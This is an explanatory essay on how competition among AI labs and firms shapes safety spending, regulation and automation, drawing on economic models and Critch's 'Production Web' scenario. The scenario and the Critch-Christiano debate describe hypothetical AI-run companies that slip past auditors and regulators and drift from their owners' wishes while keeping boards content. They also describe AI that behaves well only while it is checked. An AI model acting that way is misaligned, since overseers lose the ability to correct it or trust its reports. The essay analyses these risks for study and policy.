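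A lab that keeps a safety finding secret leaves its rivals' systems more dangerous than they need to be. Since a rival's catastrophe could hurt everyone, labs have some reason to share what they know about safety, and they do publish a good deal of it. Anthropic, for example, has released much of its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Labs have less reason to share details of their work when competitors could profit from them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It hid the raw reasoning from users, again partly for competitive reasons, though outside safety researchers would have liked to study it. Some safety research also improves capabilities, so a lab that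 publishes it may help rivals build stronger models.

Firms also learn about safety by watching what happens when others release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may also deploy too late because it is waiting for its rivals to do the experimenting. The underprovision of safety knowledge therefore doesn't always make firms deploy sooner.

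Governments usually deal with public goods by paying for them, through grants, prizes or their own research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending would be worthwhile. US policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk were spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even if the benefits to future generations were ignored. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026).

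Existential risk may also make people reluctant to pay for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that higher existential risk makes people more impatient. Someone who doubts there will be a future invests less in it, including in making it safer.

### Taking computing power from customers

A government could also require labs to do the research themselves, as the AI Futures Project proposes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra computing should come from serving customers or from capability research. He uses the scenario from his racing model, except that a regulator sets one lab's computing shares.

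If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Most of the extra safety research should come early, when customers lose less by giving up computing and the knowledge can protect every later model. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same sacrifice reduces it to 14%.

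Taking computing from customers isn't always better than taking it from capability research. When capability research ends, the computing it used could go to serving customers, so delaying that end would be a large loss. The loss would be smaller if much of that computing were unsuitable for customers, and Gan finds that capability research should then give up some computing too. In his scenario, this applies unless customers get more than 63.5% of all computing once the takeoff ends. The calculation leaves out rivals, so it misses the speeding up that offset part of the benefit in his racing model.

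All these estimates depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why this matters for a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the paper assumes, this would take at least 17 months with all the lab's computing. The 18-month takeoff and the year of delay give the regulator 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

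### Safety that buyers can't see

Firms would have a reason to pay for safety if buyers paid more for safer products. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how this incentive can fail when buyers can't judge quality, as in the market for used cars.

Suppose a careful AI service is worth $100 a month to a business and costs $80 to provide, while a careless one is worth $60 and costs $50. If two in five services are careful but buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $76. Careful firms then lose $4 on every subscription, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Once only careless services are left, buyers will pay no more than $60. The better service disappears even though buyers would have paid enough to cover its cost if they could have recognised it.

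Buyers of AI systems can find out whether a model writes working code or makes things up, but they can't easily detect a failure that happens once in a million uses, or one that will appear only in a more capable successor. In this respect AI is worse than Akerlof's used cars, whose sellers know the defects, because an AI firm may not know about these failures either, in which case it can't disclose them.

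Disclosure and outside audits are the standard remedies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades AI companies on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces its summer 2025 grades for "existential safety", meaning readiness to manage extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five companies an F. These grades let outsiders compare companies' plans and research, but they don't measure how likely a company's models are to cause a disaster.

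Auditors with access to a company's systems can see more, but some things are much easier to check than others. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. A ceiling on monthly risk is harder still to enforce, because an assessor would have to judge the probability of catastrophe, which no test measures directly. Auditors may also have an incentive to be lenient if companies choose and pay them, since a reputation for strictness could lose them business.

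### Don't reputation and investors already reward safety?

Developers have commercial reasons to be careful even without new laws. A scandal can drive away customers and frighten investors, and business clients don't want AI agents that leak their data or delete their files. Carlsmith's example of drug safety also gives a reason to doubt that careful companies lose out in the market.

These pressures probably work well for frequent failures that hurt the customer. A company soon notices if the AI software it buys keeps breaking things, and can switch to another supplier. But the same company has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Most of the benefit would go to people who aren't part of the sale, so even perfect information about safety wouldn't make the safer model worth the extra price to the company.

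Reputation doesn't remove the judgment-proof problem either, because a firm's good name and its investors' confidence are already part of what the firm is worth. The firm in the earlier example can lose its reputation, its customers and its share price, but these together come to $1 trillion, so its expected loss is still at most $10 billion.

Investors with broad holdings are a partial exception. A pension fund that owns shares in most large companies would lose far more in a $20 trillion disaster than its stake in one AI developer is worth, so it has a reason to want that developer to be careful. But the fund can't tell how safe the developer is much better than customers can. Pressing the developer to be safer also takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other investors, so safety oversight by shareholders is itself a public good.

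### Risk on behalf of people who can't trade

A market is missing when people value something but have no way to trade it. Future generations are the extreme case. They might be willing to pay a great deal for today's developers to slow down, but they can't buy anything, sue anyone or sell shares. Most people alive today are in a similar position in practice, because billions of people can't negotiate with a handful of labs. Governments can limit the risk on their behalf, but must then decide how much risk is acceptable.

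In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper published in a journal the following year, a society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone. Let g be the extra consumption from each year of use, δ the chance of extinction in that year, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The society should continue as long as

g > δ × v

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year. With a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, so the society should go ahead. With a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, so it should stop at once.

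The AI also makes people richer, which makes life more valuable, so with a 1% risk the society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer if it survives, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can bring. The society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer if it has survived, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

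Jones also asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for three benefits. In the last column, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
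| **About 1** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because each addition to wealth is worth less than the last. Longer lives can justify a large risk, since a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction.

These limits show how much a rule that suits the labs might differ from one that suits everyone. The common rule in Gan's main scenario left a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, that risk would be too high for a society that had a risk aversion of 2 and expected 10% growth and no medical gains.

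Giving more weight to future generations can make Jones's society either more or less cautious. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical progress, this extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In Jones's framework, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse because it would also prevent all future lives, so they would accept less risk.

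People alive now would disagree about the limit too. In Jones's framework, poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, so they should accept larger risks. He describes his annual extinction risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so his model is more useful for showing what the limit depends on than for calculating it. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

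### When to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study that option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy but may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

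Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. It should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage as the technology becomes more capable. Faster growth also makes benefits in the distant future more important, so a few years' delay matters less. However, sectors where a disaster would do only minor damage should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

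Private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They propose a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore. In the slower-growth example, if outsiders' yearly losses in a disaster would equal the sector's entire output, the tax would start at about 36% of output.

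A government would need to know a lot about future damage to set such taxes. A flat tax on all sectors would slow adoption, but it couldn't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date.

The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about the danger mainly by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. Gan notes that in later work by Joshua Gans, where adoption itself produces the evidence, faster adoption is generally better. Regulators may not know which kind of learning they face, so Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in. By Gan's account, this rule gives the best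 worst-case result, whichever way people learn about the danger.

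## How could competition remove people from control of the economy?

The market failures covered so far would be dangerous even if people kept making all the important economic decisions, but competition could also take those decisions away from them. A firm that hands a decision to software can act faster and save a salary. If enough firms do this, people may lose most of their say over what the economy produces. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes the "Production Web", Critch's story of how this could end in extinction.

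### The Production Web

The story begins when several technology companies develop software that can manage other companies. The software analyses a firm's accounts and messages, recommends decisions, and eventually directs the staff and settles conflicts between them. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

Highly automated firms can negotiate deals faster than firms run by people, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming a small economy that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with software and robots,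 and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail they rely on, and regulators struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Taking the companies to court is hard because US antitrust law mostly concerns whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example by raising prices, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

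Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is encoded in software that nobody can interpret. By the time people agree that these objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

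The early steps require little more than ordinary business incentives and better software, but much more would have to go wrong for the later ones to happen. A company that drained a city's water supply would break environmental and property law, so governments would have to fail to enforce those laws. The software would also have to keep pursuing production at people's expense, which it might not do if it faithfully served its owners.

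### Three versions with one ending

Critch calls this version 1a. In version 1b, engineering is automated first. Coding assistants replace engineers, companies use the assistants to build negotiation software, and management software comes later. In version 1c, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies spend their money and how this will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

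All three versions end in extinction, so the Production Web is an example of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to skip the meal.

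In the Production Web, competition keeps the economy automating even if one company stops. Suppose a regulator shuts down the most automated construction company. Its customers still want buildings, so they go to the next company, which has the same reasons to automate. If the first company had kept its human managers, it would have lost many of those customers to competitors. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, thinks the structure of the market, including things like monopolies, regulation and unions, explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

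Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that real economies would behave this way. The argument is also weaker when rules apply to every company. If a country limited automation at all its construction companies, customers couldn't switch to a more automated competitor within its borders. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving individual AI systems better objectives.

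### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the state and culture as well as the economy. These systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't function without people. An employer that needs skilled workers, or a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, has a reason to look after them even if it doesn't care about them. If AI can do the work instead, that reason disappears, and some of the deliberate controls weaken too, because a strike can't do much harm to an employer that doesn't need the strikers.

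In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. AI could reduce people's role as both workers and consumers, because people who earn less also have less to spend. Firms would have strong reasons to replace staff with AI, since they can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power and avoid the payroll taxes and workplace rules that come with human staff. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that software may soon match, which could speed up the change. Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers are safe, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

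People might stay rich through shares or government payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

States have depended on people for taxes, administration and force. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and can't antagonise them or their families too much. AI could take over much of the surveillance, policing and fighting, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this position to "rentier states", which live off oil or other outside income and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft and interpret laws.

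The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their experience can't show whether a democracy would last if the state didn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas. This limited harmful ideas, since a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create and spread material themselves, so that limit may no longer hold. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these posts entered the training data for later models. Other companies' models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People still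 did most of the spreading, but the persona survived partly because models reproduce it easily.

### How each brake weakens the others

Companies can influence the governments that might restrain them, and the public opinion that might restrain those governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money for lobbying and better tools for persuasion, while the people opposing them would have lost income.

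Fixing a problem in one system can also worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live without jobs, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the government regulated AI-generated media to prevent manipulation, it would gain power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control would help restrain the government, but it would also make it easier to influence political decisions by manipulating public opinion. Each of these measures could still be worthwhile, but relying on any one of them alone would be risky.

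### Who pays when a firm automates?

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the savings, while others bear losses that don't appear in the firm's accounts. The worker loses a wage, other businesses lose some of the worker's spending, and the government loses tax revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, everyone else also loses a little political influence, because institutions depend slightly less on people.

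*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how one firm's layoffs affect other businesses. Suppose seven identical firms share a market. A worker costs $100 and an AI can do the same job for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that laid off the worker loses only $5.

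Some jobs are harder to automate than others. In this example, the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone saves $70 per automated job and loses $5 in sales, so it automates the 65% of its jobs for which this cost is below $65. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 in lost sales from the saving and automate only 35%.

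The table shows the results for each job that existed before automation. The proportions are illustrative values from the paper, scaled to a wage of $100.

| | Jobs automated | Workers' income | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No automation** | 0% | $100.00 | $0 |
| **Firms decide together** | 35% | $75.50 | +$6.13 |
| **Firms decide separately** | 65% | $54.50 | +$1.63 |

Automating 65% of jobs instead of 35% makes both workers and owners poorer. Firms that foresee this still automate 65%, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. Firms can even end up worse off than if nobody had automated. If the AI cost $80 and were free to install, every firm would automate every job, and each would lose $15 per job.

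In this model, more competition leads to more excess automation. A monopolist would bear the whole loss in sales and stop at automating 35% of jobs, while a very large number of small firms would automate 70%. Breaking up firms would therefore make the problem worse, which complicates tkgilbert's suggestion that multipolar failure would most likely come from market failures that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

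Universal basic income and taxes on profits don't change the result, because neither affects whether replacing a particular worker is profitable. A tax of $30 on each automated job would bring firms back to 35%.

The model covers one industry and one period, and it assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on those products, the excess shrinks. The basic model also has no central bank, which could offset some of the lost spending.

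Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study that possibility in a model of the whole economy. If policymakers do nothing, automation can cause a slump because income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, AI causes a boom instead, and workers eventually consume more than before, even though their share of total income falls. The central bank may struggle to do this alone, since it would have to accept higher inflation at first and might later be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Employment subsidies would help. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and their results suggest that governments could offset much of the lost demand.

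However, preventing a slump wouldn't necessarily keep people in control, because neither model includes political influence. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model have a reason to limit automation only because they need workers as customers. The companies in the Production Web can sell to each other, so layoffs would barely reduce their sales. Even if all of them decided together how much to automate, they would have little reason to keep people employed.

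### Layoffs and delegation so far

In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite CNBC reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in more than half the cases. These explanations come mostly from the companies themselves, and an executive may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that the company hired too many people. In March 2026, the researchers wrote that displacement was not yet large enough for the effect they predict to be visible. The clearest sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs.

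There is less evidence about how many decisions companies have handed over to AI. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that algorithms already made some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation, but that people still guided most economic activity. Human oversight may weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that motivating people to check AI's work properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable.

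### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his reading, all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the problem worse. He expects organised resistance, as in 1811 and 1812, when English textile workers smashed power looms. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

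Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. People who expected such AI might even act in time to prevent it. Countries would also respond in different ways. The European Union's stronger worker protections might soften job losses, for example, while China's government could control how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that the loss of control would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

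The gradual accounts include some resistance. In version 1c of the Production Web, people demand a shutdown, but governments can't carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation, protest and revolution, and explain why AI could weaken each. Jedlička notes their point about automated security forces but thinks they treat conflict only in passing.

The best reply to him is that resistance needs leverage. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. Workers whose employer has already replaced them can't stop production by striking, and protesters have less power against a government that doesn't need human police. Resistance would therefore work best early, when AI's benefits are obvious and the loss of control is still hard to see. A movement that won in one country might also leave it poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and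 colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up as the ones where people have the least influence.

That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Restraint might not set a country back much, and its rivals could face revolts too. Mass layoffs could also provoke strong opposition long before governments had automated their police. The outcome depends largely on whether people organise before they lose their leverage, and neither side has shown which would come first. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

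## If every AI system served its owner faithfully, could the outcome still be a disaster?

The Production Web might have ended differently if its software had served the companies' owners faithfully. Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its owner or operator wants. If intent alignment were enough to prevent a multipolar failure, the remaining problem would be mostly technical. Otherwise, rivals could build obedient AI and still end up in a catastrophe that none of them wanted.

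*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes a mild case of obedient AI producing a bad result. An AI that writes tailored cover letters helps the applicant who uses it, but when everyone uses one, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right candidate. In 2021, in the comments under Critch's post, several researchers debated whether something similar could end in extinction.

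### Why wouldn't the software warn its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what harmful decision a faithful automated chief executive would make on behalf of its shareholders. He could think of two explanations. The chief executive might have handed control to software that wasn't faithful, in which case the cause would be ordinary misalignment. Or it might be unable to help people without losing to competitors, in which case Christiano wanted to know exactly what it would have to give up to help them. A faithful company could automate fully, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as they did, and still spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished.

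He also asked why a faithful AI wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help, since its owners would die in the catastrophe too. If food and oxygen ran short, he argued, the AI should work as hard to secure them as it did to get electricity for its factories.

Critch answered that boards would give up the meetings where such conversations happen. At first, the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the board's corrections keep its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone without falling behind. The boards are in the same trap as the two labs, except that they give up oversight instead of safety precautions. Critch therefore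 sees this as a failure of bargaining between firms.

Christiano doesn't accept that such an AI is faithful. If it keeps the board happy with each decision while the company drifts away from what the board really wants, he considers it a central example of misalignment. He takes the same view of an AI that behaves well only while someone can check on it.

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small imperfections multiply. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the fit between a company and its owners' wishes, only about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. But if the company notices and reverses its mistakes, they don't multiply, and an error rate of one in 10,000 means about one mistake to fix over the same period. Critch doubts that slightly misaligned systems would reliably correct themselves this way.

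Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different kinds of check. If a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the AI might be only slightly misaligned, as Critch assumed. If each check took a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano would be right that something was badly wrong with it. But even a quick check could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors' software made thousands of decisions in the meantime.

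### Could the AI systems work out how to cooperate?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, also thought the software in Critch's stories was misaligned. She accepted that AI systems with different owners could interact in ways that left all the owners worse off. But she argued that owners with faithful AI could ask it to design AI that is better at cooperating, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they assigned a small chance to others doing the same. She thought the question needed more research, but suggested that making each AI faithful to its own user might be enough.

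Another commenter imagined many automated chief executives independently telling their boards that the race was heading toward a bad outcome, proposing a joint limit, and starting to look for partners.

For this to work, the AI has to become good at negotiating before its owners make commitments they can't take back. A third commenter showed how that could go wrong with a version of Critch's war between automated warning systems, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are faithful but poor at predicting how an enemy will react. The systems set up the automatic threats themselves and assure their leaders in good faith that this is safe.

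Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, doubted that leaders would give such complete control of nuclear weapons to systems so bad at forecasting. The commenter replied that leaders might see AI outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at forecasting too. The example at least shows that an AI's faithfulness isn't enough to prevent disaster if the AI misjudges the danger.

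Shulman also argued that power is held by few enough actors to make a deal feasible. He gave rough figures in 2021: the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He expected their leaders to force a slowdown if faithful AI advisers told them that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die.

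He accepted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries catch up with the great powers before those powers could block them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with faithful advisers, though he considered it unlikely. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

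### Do those who care only about growth win?

Critch's position also relies on a selection argument like the one in "Meditations on Moloch". Looking after people takes resources, so firms or states that do it grow more slowly than those that pursue only growth, and their share of the economy shrinks every year.

How fast this happens depends on the kind of cost. Suppose two blocs of countries start equally rich. One grows at 10% a year, while the other looks after its people. The table shows the caring bloc's later share of their combined wealth.

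| Cost of caring for people | Share after 20 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Two points of growth every year (8% instead of 10%)** | 41% | 14% |
| **The same sum every year, starting at 2% of the bloc's wealth** | 45% | 44% |
| **A single payment of 2% of the bloc's wealth** | 49.5% | 49.5% |

If the bloc spends the same sum every year, it grows by 8% in the first year, the same as if it had permanently given up two percentage points of growth. But by year 20, the bloc is more than five times richer, and that sum is less than 0.4% of its wealth. Even if spending on people rose by 3% a year, the bloc's share would settle at about 42%. The selection argument therefore holds only if the handicap of caring for people stays large relative to the economy as the economy grows.

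Shulman had earlier argued that in the very long run, keeping human values would be almost no competitive disadvantage. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space, one that cares only about expanding and one that wants to create happy lives. The second can also put expansion first, and start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. Until then, the only difference is that its probes carry some extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Because the reachable universe is finite, such a small handicap would never have time to build up.

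The economist Robin Hanson replied that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program patience into a machine than to find it in a person. The argument is harder to apply to people on Earth, who can't put off eating and breathing until the competition is over. Caring for them therefore takes some resources early, when a small lead might matter most.

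Christiano estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and one investor reinvested 95%, that investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only about 31%, and the investor would be nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought ignoring human values would give a larger advantage early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about power and efficiency emerges in one of them and makes it more productive, so the other copies the group's methods or invests in its companies. Eventually, people who think like that group run both cultures.

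Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake should gain it faster than people who want to use it for others later, since a patient investor can copy a rival's methods without adopting its aims. Critch replied with an idea from Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, that groups whose members share values cooperate more easily. Christiano objected that the companies in the Production Web compete with each other for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese manufacturers just to increase world production would lose out to one that sold them. Critch said that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained, but companies that care about people could make the same agreement.

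If the only cost is food, housing and clean air, the numbers support Shulman and Christiano's view. Oversight is more likely to be a recurring handicap, because a company that waits for human approval falls further behind as software gets faster. But if its AI would remain faithful without that approval, the company could stop waiting. The selection argument is therefore strongest if AI needs constant checking, but Christiano would say that such an AI was never faithful.

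A falling share isn't always harmful either. After 100 years of 8% growth, the caring bloc in the table is about 2,200 times richer than it was, so its people could live extremely well on 14% of the total. The danger is that the other bloc, with 86%, might take what they have. Christiano thought this was the most obvious way competition would do harm, through war or a scramble for resources in space, and that researchers should think about treaties that could prevent it.

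### Would AI make deals easier to reach?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many externalities privately if bargaining were cheap. If a factory's smoke does more harm than its production is worth, the neighbours can pay it to stop, or refuse to sell it the right to pollute. But finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs too much, so governments make rules instead.

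In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could remove much of that cost. In one of his examples, a delivery truck is about to enter a street where a child has asthma. The family's AI quotes a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's AI either pays it or takes another route. In another, ten thousand residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Shahidi and colleagues add that AI agents can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for longer, because they don't get tired or run out of time. They also expect AI to make it cheaper to enforce commitments and check who is on the other side of a deal.

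Software could also allow a kind of commitment that is difficult for people to make. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, a player can then commit to cooperating if and only if it can verify that the other will cooperate. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium when neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

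This would change the earlier two-lab example, in which each lab got 47.5 if both were careful and 32.5 if both went fast. Suppose each lab lets software control its development, and the software is careful if it can verify that the other lab's software will be careful too, but otherwise goes fast. Both labs are then careful and get 47.5. If one lab switches to software that always goes fast, the other lab's software detects this and goes fast as well, so the lab that switched gets 32.5. Neither lab gains by switching, so competition no longer pushes both to go fast.

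However, it's also a program equilibrium for both labs to submit software that always goes fast, because neither would gain by changing its program alone. Conditional promises make the better outcome possible but don't guarantee it. They do support Kosoy's point about small chances, because a lab loses nothing by making its caution conditional if its rival always goes fast, and it gains if its rival's caution is conditional too. It would lose out only against a rival that was careful no matter what, since it could have exploited that rival by going fast.

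Verification is the difficult part. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are now better at this, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But an advanced AI system is a huge network of numbers, which is much harder to read than a short program. A lab could also show its rival one system while running another.

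*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which Critch co-wrote, shows that when institutions can read each other's procedures, some that seem bound to work against each other will cooperate, and some that seem bound to cooperate will not. Some designs encourage others to cooperate without leaving the institution open to exploitation. Such a design would be valuable to rival labs, but a board would need to understand it well before trusting its company to it.

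### What could still block a deal

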